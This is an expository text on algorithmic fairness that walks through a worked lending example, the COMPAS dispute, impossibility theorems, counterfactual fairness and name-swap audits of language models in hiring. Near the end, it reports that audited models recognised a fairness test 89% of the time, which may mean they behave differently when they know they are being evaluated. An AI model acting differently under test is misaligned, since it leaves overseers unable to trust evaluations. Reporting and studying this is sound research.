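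Calibration is also hard to check in small subgroups. If 25 people share a score of 0.6 and the score is right, the share who repay will often differ from 60% by 10 percentage points or more through chance alone. An auditor who tests thousands of such groups will find many false alarms, and an algorithm that corrected them all would be fitting noise. Ignoring small groups avoids this but leaves their members unprotected, including, perhaps, people who belong to several minorities at once.

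Hu mentions multicalibration briefly and says that it makes progress only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. Still, part of the objection loses its force. The argument that only a perfect predictor is calibrated everywhere relies on groups such as "people who score 0.3 and will repay", which nobody can identify when the lender decides. Fairness can hardly require a lender to use facts that do not yet exist. The dilemma is also weaker, because the algorithm needs a list of candidate groups but nobody has to say which one is right for Emily.

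Hu's point about individuals still holds. If nothing in the lender's records distinguishes the excellent risks among the group B applicants who score 0.3, the algorithm cannot identify them. Their score can be calibrated in every group on the list and still be wrong for each of them. Somebody also has to choose the list of groups, the tolerance and the features to record, much as somebody must choose the similarity metric in individual fairness.

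## Why the group criteria conflict

In 2016, ProPublica's reporters tested COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then searched public records for new arrests within two years. They counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk.

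| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Among those with a new arrest, it rated white people as low risk far more often than Black people. ProPublica based its accusation of bias largely on these two gaps.

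Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row of the table shows. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the same data and found that both sides' figures were correct. The scores were roughly calibrated by race, but the error rates differed at every cutoff she examined, including the higher one some critics preferred. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the company had taken the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified.

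*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too large a share of people with new arrests, which raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### An identity that links the error rates

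Chouldechova showed that no adjustment could have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FNR its false negative rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its positive predictive value. The true positives make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group without the target outcome, gives the false positive rate:

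FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

A group's false positive rate is the product of three factors: the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, the ratio of false to true positives, and the share of reoffenders the tool flags. For Black defendants this is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, and for white defendants it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. If a tool had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 35% for both races, only the first factor would differ, because the base rates do. The false positive rates would still be 44% and 27%. Equalising them would make the predictive values or the false negative rates unequal, unless the tool made no false positives or identified no reoffenders.

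The identity does not show that the gap had to be this large. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the Black false positive rate would have been 1.63 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.91, mostly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap affects penalties under a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the races is the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were ten months longer than the minimum, then by ProPublica's figures, Black defendants in this group would get about two months more on average than white defendants.

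### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that needs no cutoff. It considers calibration within groups and two conditions that extend equal error rates to scores. Balance for the positive class requires that people with the target outcome have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people without it. All three conditions can hold together only if the score predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

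The lender's two groups show how the proof works. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people in it who would repay. In group A, the scores of the 500 people who score 0.9 add up to 450, and 450 of those people would repay. Adding the rest of group A brings both totals to 690. In group B, both totals are 510.

Let *x* be the average score of people who would default and *y* the average score of people who would repay. If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in the two groups, so

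310*x* + 690*y* = 690,

490*x* + 510*y* = 510.

The first equation rearranges to *x* = 2.23(1 − *y*) and the second to *x* = 1.04(1 − *y*), with rounded coefficients. Both can be true only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

The lender's actual scores are calibrated but far from perfect, so they have to be unbalanced. People who would repay score 0.77 on average in group A and 0.62 in group B. People who would default average 0.51 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

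Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the common base rate as their score meets all three, but an informative score may not. In Hedden's coin example, half the coins in each room land heads and the scores are calibrated, yet neither balance condition holds. The theorem also applies regardless of how the scores are produced, so a loan officer who estimated each applicant's chances by hand would face the same conflict.

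Statistical parity can also conflict with other criteria when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Under equalized odds, the two groups' selection rates therefore differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that both conditions can hold only if base rates are equal or the decisions are random, which makes TPR and FPR equal. Under the lender's cheapest rule for equalized odds, TPR and FPR were 42 points apart and base rates differed by 0.18, so approval rates differed by about 8 points (0.18 × 42). Kleinberg and colleagues point out that calibration also rules out equal average scores when base rates differ, because each group's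 average score must equal its base rate.

### How much unfairness must remain

These theorems establish that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate the amount for any score that is calibrated overall, so that 60% of all the people who score 0.6 have the target outcome, whether or not this is true in each group. For such a score,

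weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = MSE × [P(*G* = A | *Y* = 1) − P(*G* = A | *Y* = 0)].

Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' repayment rates at a given score. Imbalance is the gap between their average scores, measured separately among people who would repay and people who would default. The weight on each gap is the share of all applicants it concerns, multiplied by group A's share of those applicants and by group B's share. A gap therefore counts most where both groups have many people. MSE is the mean squared error, and the bracket is group A's share of repayers minus its share of defaulters. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

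The lender's mean squared error is 0.177. Group A contributes 690 of the 1,200 people who would repay (57.5%) and 310 of the 800 who would default (38.75%), a difference of 0.1875. The budget is therefore 0.177 × 0.1875, or about 0.033. On the left-hand side, miscalibration is zero. The gap of 0.152 among repayers, weighted by 0.6 × 0.575 × 0.425, or 0.147, adds 0.022. The gap of 0.115 among defaulters, weighted by 0.095, adds 0.011, which brings the total to 0.033, equal to the budget.

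The proof splits the covariance between group and repayment, a measure of how strongly the two go together, into three parts. One part appears as miscalibration, another as imbalance, and the score captures the third by distinguishing repayers from defaulters. The captured share equals the share of the variation in repayment that the score explains. For the lender, the covariance is 0.045 and the score explains 26% of the variation, so the two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration and imbalance, must together account for the other 74% of the covariance, or 0.033.

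The table compares the lender's scores with three alternatives. In the second row, the lender has bought the data that separate the 100 good risks from the other 400 people in group B who score 0.3.

| Scores | MSE | Miscalibration | Imbalance, repayers | Imbalance, defaulters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's own | 0.177 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| With better data on group B | 0.155 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
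| Everyone at their group's base rate | 0.232 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Everyone at 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |

The bracket depends only on who would repay, so the lender can't change it by adjusting its scores. The total therefore falls whenever the scores become more accurate, rises whenever they become less accurate, and stays the same if an intervention leaves accuracy unchanged. In that last case, any reduction in one component is offset by an increase in another. Giving everyone a score of 0.6 removes all the imbalance but adds a larger amount of miscalibration.

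Better data on group B reduces the total imbalance but does not narrow every gap. The imbalance shrinks among repayers and nearly doubles among defaulters, because group B's defaulters receive lower scores than before while the scores of group A's defaulters stay the same.

Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. In Hedden's example, people whose coins land heads score 0.17 more on average in room A than in room B, while people whose coins land tails score 0.17 less. The two gaps have equal weight, so they sum to zero even though both balance conditions fail. Elzayn and Goldin suggest that a regulator who objects to such offsets could limit the largest gap instead of the sum, and they do not claim that one gap morally makes up for the other.

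They tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS, US census income, German credit applicants, and customers of a Portuguese bank. In the first experiment, they trained four kinds of model on increasing numbers of features and adjusted the scores to be calibrated overall. Total unfairness closely followed the predicted line and fell as accuracy improved. Because the identity must hold for any calibrated score, this result mainly shows that an auditor can estimate the identity's terms from a limited sample.

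The second experiment is more informative about existing fairness software. Elzayn and Goldin tested methods from two widely used packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that methods reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. Most also reduced accuracy and so increased the total. They then trained a model with a penalty on imbalance. As they raised the penalty, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total grew. Penalizing imbalance in the positive class alone also reduced it in the negative class on some datasets, but on COMPAS it reversed the sign of the negative-class gap.

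### What a finite checklist can prove

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that an auditor cannot rule out every fairness violation by testing a finite list of criteria. In its framework, a criterion requires the average of some function of people's features to be the same in both groups. For statistical parity, the function is 1 for people the model approves and 0 for everyone else. If the two groups' features have different distributions, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still violates another criterion of the same kind.

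The proof represents the difference between the two distributions as a vector, δ, in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion is a direction in that space, and the model satisfies it when the direction is at right angles to δ. Even a model that satisfies every listed criterion violates the one in the direction of δ, because δ has a length greater than zero and so is not at right angles to itself.

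The theorem assumes that the groups' data differ and that the space comes from a characteristic kernel, a measure of similarity between data points that gives any two different distributions different positions in the space. It does not assume unequal base rates. Versions of the theorem also cover equal error rates and calibration, which compare other distributions.

The theorem shows less about fairness than its conclusion suggests, because any statistical difference between the groups can count as a violation. For example, the model might fail a criterion that compares how many applicants in each group own a bicycle. Someone who thinks fairness requires a few particular conditions can check only those. A short list of criteria can also be enough in simple cases. Because the lender uses only three scores, equal approval rates at two different cutoffs would prove that both groups had the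 same distribution of scores.

Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate which criteria detect the most difference. On the COMPAS data, the best two left a difference too small to measure. However, the best criteria are mathematical combinations computed from the data, and they may not resemble the error rates and selection rates that auditors usually check.

### Tolerating small violations

Few people would object to a gap of one percentage point between groups. Elzayn and Goldin cite 2023 experiments by Bell and colleagues, who found that models, especially accurate ones, could often satisfy several criteria at once if small violations were allowed. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three of their conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The smaller the violations allowed, the closer prediction must be to perfect or the base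 rates to equal.

The accounting identity implies that if the lender keeps its scores calibrated in both groups and no more accurate than now, the weighted average of its two score gaps must be about 14 points. To reduce that average to 5 points, the lender would have to cut its mean squared error from 0.177 to about 0.064. If it equalised the average score among repayers alone, at its present accuracy, the gap among defaulters would have to be 35 points.

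Matsui Smola and Smola prove a similar limit for decisions that combine statistical parity with equalized odds. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate measures how well a rule separates repayers from defaulters. In either group, this difference cannot exceed the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger gap in error rates, divided by the gap in base rates. If the lender allowed gaps of 2 points in selection rates and in error rates, the limit would be 0.04/0.18, or 22 points. Its current cutoff of 0.5 achieves 36 points in group A and 42 in group B. Small tolerances are practical when base rates are close, but they would make this lender's score much less useful.

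### Weakening calibration

Equalized odds also conflicts with base rate tracking, a weaker condition than calibration that requires only that the gap in the groups' average scores match the gap in their base rates. If both balance conditions hold, the lender's average scores for the two groups differ by 0.18(*y* − *x*). This equals the base-rate gap of 0.18 only if *y* − *x* = 1, which again means perfect prediction. Stewart, Eva and colleagues proved this in general.

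*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker condition than calibration, Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores that its members receive. A tool would fail this condition if it gave every member of a group a risk score above 0.25 when only 25% of them reoffended. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

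For example, the lender could take its cheapest rule for equalized odds and report a score of 0.8 for everyone it approves and 0.4 for everyone it refuses. Repayers would have the same average score in both groups, as would defaulters. The base rates of 0.69 and 0.51 both lie between the two scores. But applicants with a score of 0.8 would have an 85% chance of repaying in group A and a 72% chance in group B, while those with a score of 0.4 would have a 48% chance in group A and a 30% chance in group B. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to prefer applicants from group A over applicants from group B with the same score, which calibration is supposed to prevent.

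Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that Spanning is weak. Giving one member of each group a 0 and another a 1 satisfies it, whatever scores the others get. They reply that without knowing people's outcomes in advance, nobody can exploit this and be sure of also satisfying equalized odds. They are right that exact equality can't be guaranteed, but if the groups were large and the lender gave each applicant a 0 or a 1 by coin toss, Spanning would almost certainly hold and the error rates would differ only slightly, by chance. Spanning and equalized odds together therefore do not ensure that a score contains any information. Nielsen and Stewart offer them only as necessary conditions, and allow that fairness may require more.

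### Using different criteria at different stages

An institution can also require its scores to be calibrated and its decisions to have equal error rates across groups. Elzayn and Goldin credit Reich and Vijaykumar with showing in 2020 that these requirements can be compatible. The lender's rule for equalized odds already meets both, since it uses calibrated scores.

The conflict then reappears in the decisions. Under this rule, 85% of approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 72% in group B, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's identity implies. People with the same score also have different chances of getting a loan depending on their group. The arrangement suits an institution that wants undistorted estimates and has a separate moral reason to equalise errors, but it does not satisfy someone who thinks equal scores should lead to equal treatment.

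### Comparing only similar people

Beigang (2023) argues in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* that equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold if the right people are compared. He modifies the two criteria with matching, a method from causal research. Matching builds datasets in which the groups have similar characteristics (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*).

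Suppose an auditor pairs the lender's applicants across the two groups by score, which gives 700 pairs, with 200 at 0.9, 300 at 0.6 and 200 at 0.3. Both groups then have a base rate of 60%. With the cutoff at 0.5, both also have a true positive rate of 86%, a false positive rate of 50% and a predictive value of 72%. The criteria no longer conflict, even though the lender's decisions haven't changed.

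But matching removes 300 people who score 0.9 from group A and 300 who score 0.3 from group B, and these 600 people account for the whole difference between the groups. Whether an auditor should set that difference aside depends on what caused it. If the scores understate the reliability of some people in group B, matching on the scores will hide that error. Beigang's approach is most convincing when there are independent reasons to think the characteristics used for matching are a fair basis for the decision.

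The philosopher Sune Holm argues that the criteria share John Broome's idea of fairness, that people's claims to a good should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. In his view, the criteria disagree about what gives someone a claim, such as whether they would in fact repay a loan. This makes the moral question clearer, but an institution still has to decide what gives someone a claim, because the criteria still conflict mathematically.

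### Changing the conditions that cause the conflict

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller trace the impossibility results to imperfect prediction and unequal base rates, either of which can change. If group B's base rate rose from 51% to 60% while the lender's mean squared error stayed the same, the total in the accounting identity would fall from 0.033 to 0.017. In Broward County, some of the gap in base rates may come from differences in policing, since the data are arrest records. To that extent, a better measure of crime would reduce the conflict even if people behaved the same way.

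The choice of target also matters, because the theorems concern yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin give an example with a continuous outcome, such as the share of a loan that someone repays. Suppose this share is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the lender knows only whether each applicant will repay more than half. The lender predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for those who won't. Group A makes up 90% of the first set and 10% of the second, but within each set, repayment is distributed the same way in both groups. Each prediction then equals the average share repaid in both groups, and people who repay the same share get the same prediction, even though group A repays more on average and the predictions are imperfect.

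This depends on the lender knowing exactly who will repay more than half and who will repay less. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if one group's share of applicants rises steadily with the amount repaid and the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome. In their example, the average prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 between people who repay just under half and people who repay just over half.

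## Causal and counterfactual fairness

Group statistics can show that two groups differ, but not why. Suppose the lender finds that its applicants from group B have spent fewer years in steady work than those from group A, and repay less often. Employers may pass over members of group B, who then find steady work later. Or the lender may have advertised to group B mainly at universities, so its applicants from that group are younger. The lender's records of group, years in work and repayment could be identical in both cases, but only in the first have applicants lost years of work because of their group. Recording ages would distinguish these two explanations but leave others open. Hardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing two hypothetical worlds with the same statistics but different causes.

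### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram represents an explanation by drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If employers are responsible for the gap, the lender's diagram has these arrows:

group → years in steady work → repayment

diligence → years in steady work

"Diligence" stands for everything else that affects how long someone has worked. It is a background factor, meaning its causes lie outside the diagram, and the lender cannot observe it. If group B's applicants were merely younger, the diagram would have no arrow from group to years in work.

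Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, explain that a full causal model also needs an equation for each variable that has causes within the model. Suppose these are the lender's equations:

- In group A, years in work = diligence.
- In group B, years in work = diligence − 5.
- In both groups, chance of repaying = years in work / 10.

Diligence here is the number of years a person would have worked if they belonged to group A. Members of group B lose four years of work because employers hire them late and another year because they more often leave work to care for relatives.

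### Counterfactual fairness in three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Everything that group membership caused in the person's life has to change along with it. In symbols, a score *S* is counterfactually fair to members of group B if

P(*S*(*G*←A) = *s* | *X* = *x*, *G* = B) = P(*S*(*G*←B) = *s* | *X* = *x*, *G* = B), for every score *s*.

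*X* is the set of recorded features, and *S*(*G*←A) is the score the same person would have had as a member of group A. The corresponding condition must hold for members of group A.

Take an applicant from group B with three years of steady work. The lender divides years by ten, gives a score of 0.3 and refuses the loan. The test has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from what the lender knows. Three years of work in group B imply a diligence of 8.
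2. Change the group from B to A in the equations.
3. Recompute the prediction. The person would have worked for eight years and scored 0.8.

The lender would have approved this applicant had they been in group A, so its decision is unfair by this definition. Yet the lender never used the applicant's group, and 0.3 is the applicant's true chance of repaying. In more realistic models, the first step gives a probability distribution over possible background factors.

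Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not cause. The lender could therefore base its score on diligence. If the groups are equally large and equally diligent, the most accurate such score for this applicant is 0.55, the average of 0.3 and 0.8. A member of group A who has worked for eight years also gets 0.55. The lender approves both, although it expects to lose 0.4 on the loan to the first applicant.

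This score is badly miscalibrated, and Kusner and colleagues accept this. They argue that when group membership affects repayment itself, accurate prediction of repayment carries past injustice into new decisions. In a later defence, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), their co-author Silva asks whether a loan helps an applicant who has a real risk of default. Silva answers that society could share the cost of default, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

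Fairness and accuracy need not conflict if the protected attribute has no effect on the target. In an example from the 2017 paper, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race cancels out the effect of race and leaves only aggressiveness. This model is both fairer and more accurate, but the insurer has to use race to build it, which may legally count as disparate treatment.

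### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam scores. They believed race and sex influenced all of these, so they could not use any recorded feature directly. They built two fair models in different ways.

The first, Fair K, assumes that an unobserved quantity, knowledge, affects college grades, exam scores and first-year grades. It estimates each student's knowledge from their results, race and sex, and uses only this estimate to make the prediction. The second, Fair Add, predicts each student's college grades and exam score from race and sex alone, then bases its final prediction on the differences between the student's actual results and those predicted. A student gets credit for doing better than expected for their race and sex.

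The researchers fitted the models to 80% of the students and measured their errors on the rest:

| Model | What it uses | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Differences from the results expected for race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were about 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. To test the two ordinary models for fairness, the researchers assumed that the knowledge diagram was correct and used it to generate students' results with their real race or sex and with a different one. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though the unaware model came closer to being fair. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted diagram had only a weak link from sex to grades and exam scores.

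The study shows that the method works on real records with a modest loss of accuracy. It can't show that the resulting models are fair, because their fairness depends on causal diagrams that the researchers chose. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally test causal methods by assuming that the causal model is correct, and that checking it is a separate task.

### Choosing which routes to allow

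Counterfactual fairness blocks every route from the protected attribute to the decision. Path-specific fairness blocks only some of them. If *D*(Π) is the decision after a change of group that takes effect only along the forbidden routes, Π, the condition is

E[*D*(Π) | *W*] = E[*D* | *W*],

where *W* is whatever information about applicants the comparison holds fixed.

In the lending example, suppose the lender forbids the route through late hiring but allows the one through care for relatives. The applicant with three years of work would then have had seven years and a score of 0.7, so the refusal is still unfair. If the lender forbids only the route through care, the applicant would have had four years and a score of 0.4, and would still have been refused. The facts and equations are the same in both cases, and the answer depends on whether leaving work to care for relatives is a free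 choice or a burden that society places on group B.

Kusner and colleagues make such a judgement about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men. In their simplified diagram, the gap arose because women applied to more competitive courses. They consider the gap acceptable if the choice of course was under the applicants' control. Someone who thinks schools had steered girls away from the courses with more places could accept the same diagram but reject the conclusion.

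*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which acceptable and unacceptable effects of race are hard to separate. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both how prepared they are for college and how they score on an admissions test. A college might accept the influence of race on the score through preparation but not through test coaching. Preparation and coaching both affect the same score, so the college needs a causal model to divide it into an acceptable part and an unacceptable one.

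*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) argues that a model has to disregard a person's actual values for every variable downstream of the attribute on an unfair route. If late hiring is unfair and people save out of their wages, for example, the lender could not use an applicant's actual savings either.

### Models that no data can test

Kusner and colleagues admit that many different sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments. The lender's original scores show how much can depend on the choice. Suppose that group membership affects scores and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If the 1,000 applicants from group B had belonged to group A, 500 of them would then have scored 0.9, 300 would have scored 0.6 and 200 would have scored 0.3. The data do not show which people would have had which scores. Here are two possibilities:

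| Applicants in group B | Actual score | Score in group A, model 1 | Score in group A, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In model 1, everyone keeps their rank. In model 2, group membership greatly harms 300 people and does no harm to the rest. Both models fit the lender's records perfectly, and no experiment could distinguish them because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

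Suppose the lender adopts its cheapest rule for statistical parity, which approves everyone who scores 0.9 in group A and everyone who scores 0.9 or 0.6 in group B. In model 1 the rule is counterfactually fair, because nobody's decision would change if their group did. In model 2, the 300 people in group B who score 0.6 would have been refused in group A, and 300 of those who score 0.3 would have been approved there, so the rule is unfair to 600 of the 1,000.

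The example also bears on whether the causal definition adds anything to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies one definition satisfies the other, at most after a trivial change. Silva replies that equal selection rates guarantee counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as those of model 1. Counterfactual fairness also doesn't always produce equal rates. If applicants from group B are younger only because of where the lender advertised, their group did not cause their age. A lender that used age would then satisfy counterfactual fairness while approving group B at a lower rate.

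Untestable assumptions are a serious problem for a rule that an auditor is supposed to enforce. Kusner and colleagues treat these assumptions as provisional conjectures and suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. Exact fairness under both models in the table would force the lender to give every applicant the same chance of a loan, so this remedy works only if the approximation is loose.

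Silva prefers to report the range of answers that the data allow. At the lender's usual cutoff of 0.5, at least 300 and possibly all of the 500 people it refuses in group B would have been approved in group A. The range still depends on the assumption that the groups are otherwise alike, but it shows that most of those refusals depend on group membership, though not which ones.

### What causal fairness costs

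Nilforoshan and colleagues, including Sharad Goel, who defends the single cutoff, object to the consequences of causal fairness conditions even when the causal model is known. They simulated 100,000 college applicants, a third of them from a group with fewer educational opportunities. The college could admit half of them and knew only each applicant's race and test score. It valued admitting an applicant at their chance of graduating, plus 0.25 if they were from the disadvantaged group.

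The researchers computed the college's best policy under each of several causal conditions. In every case, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more people from the disadvantaged group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was to admit every applicant with a probability of one half. Blocking only the route from opportunities to test scores gave the same best policy.

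The lottery result follows from considering the applicant with the best chance of admission under a fair policy. Had their race been different, they might have had any test score, because race affects different people's scores differently. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance across those possible scores. No one has a better chance, so the average can equal theirs only if everyone of the other race has that same chance, whatever their score. Applying the same reasoning to an applicant of the other race shows that everyone of the first race has that chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could select by age but still not by test score.

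Their more general theorem concerns decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, but differ in how much they value diversity. For almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness has an available alternative that all these decision-makers would prefer. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that a population chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

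The proof starts from the fact that only policies with one cutoff for each group avoid this criticism. The number of places and a single fairness requirement determine those cutoffs, so any further requirement can hold only by coincidence and would fail after a slight change in the population. The argument does not depend on causation, and Nilforoshan and colleagues extend it to ordinary equalized odds. It assumes that applicants' value to the decision-maker varies continuously, so it does not directly apply to a lender with only three scores.

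The lottery result also has exceptions. If race shifted everyone's test score by the same amount, the college could satisfy fairness with two cutoffs that differed by that amount. The five lost years in the lender's example are a uniform shift of this kind, and Fair Add relies on a similar assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues think real effects are rarely so uniform.

Silva points out that counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions, and that an institution can add other aims when it makes decisions, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds. Such aims help with diversity, but a fair prediction in the simulation would still be the same for everyone, because the argument for the lottery applies to any number that a college computes from race and test score alone.

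A defender could also say that the theorem is only about outcomes, while fairness concerns how people are treated. Someone who thinks it is wrong for race to influence a decision may accept that fewer students will graduate as a result. That position is coherent, but it is hard to defend a lottery as a way to help the disadvantaged group when another policy would admit more of its members.

*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the result and proposes a different causal test. It compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate that group would have if the college did not exist, and many efficient policies pass. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have the college openly state its preference for diversity as one of its goals, although US colleges can no longer give weight to race itself. Their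 approach still requires causal reasoning, since the college has to estimate how admission would affect each applicant.

### Whether race can be a cause

The causal definition depends on what would have happened if someone's race had been different, and critics doubt that this question has a definite answer. The statistician Paul Holland popularised the motto "no causation without manipulation" in 1986, and nobody can assign people a race as a doctor assigns a drug. Nor is it clear how much would change along with race. For a Black applicant, the change might cover only appearance, or also the childhood neighbourhood, or even the race of the parents and grandparents. Kusner and colleagues say that if a person's race is protected, the mother's race usually should be too. But the further back the change goes, the less sense it makes to speak of the same applicant.

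Some critics go further and argue that race partly consists of things such as where people live and how others treat them. If they are right, changing someone's race while holding those things fixed would be impossible, and changing all of them at once would not isolate a cause.

Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. The counterfactual question then becomes meaningful once the modeller has listed these changes, but different lists can lead to different verdicts on the same lender. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers criteria that do not require imagining a change of race. Its results on the law school data show that using these criteria instead can lead to a different choice of model.

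A narrower reply is to change only what the decision-maker perceives. For example, researchers can actually change the name on a job application before an employer reads it. This avoids most of the puzzle about identity, but it covers much less than the original definition because it leaves out every effect that race had on the applicant before the employer read the application.

### Swapping names in applications to language models

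In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés under names common among either Black or white Americans. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Researchers now run the same test on large language models, which some employers use to screen applicants.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is one of the largest such audits. It used 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, each assessed all 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time, answering yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

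The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a recent field experiment with large US employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as unequal treatment.

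These averages understate how often the name mattered. The model with the largest gap, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the Black name and others the white one. Kusner and colleagues warned that an average effect near zero can hide discrimination against half of the people and in favour of the other half. However, some of the 3,643 differences may have nothing to do with race, because a model might react to any change of name. Swapping two names from the same group would help show how much of the effect is due to race. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, makes this comparison by changing "Keisha" to "Aaliyah".

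In a later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five models, again changing only names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction, though they could not exclude small effects, especially when models ranked candidates for loans or triage. When they showed the models identical applications side by side and later asked what the request had been for, the models identified a fairness test 89% of the time. An obvious test may therefore measure how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

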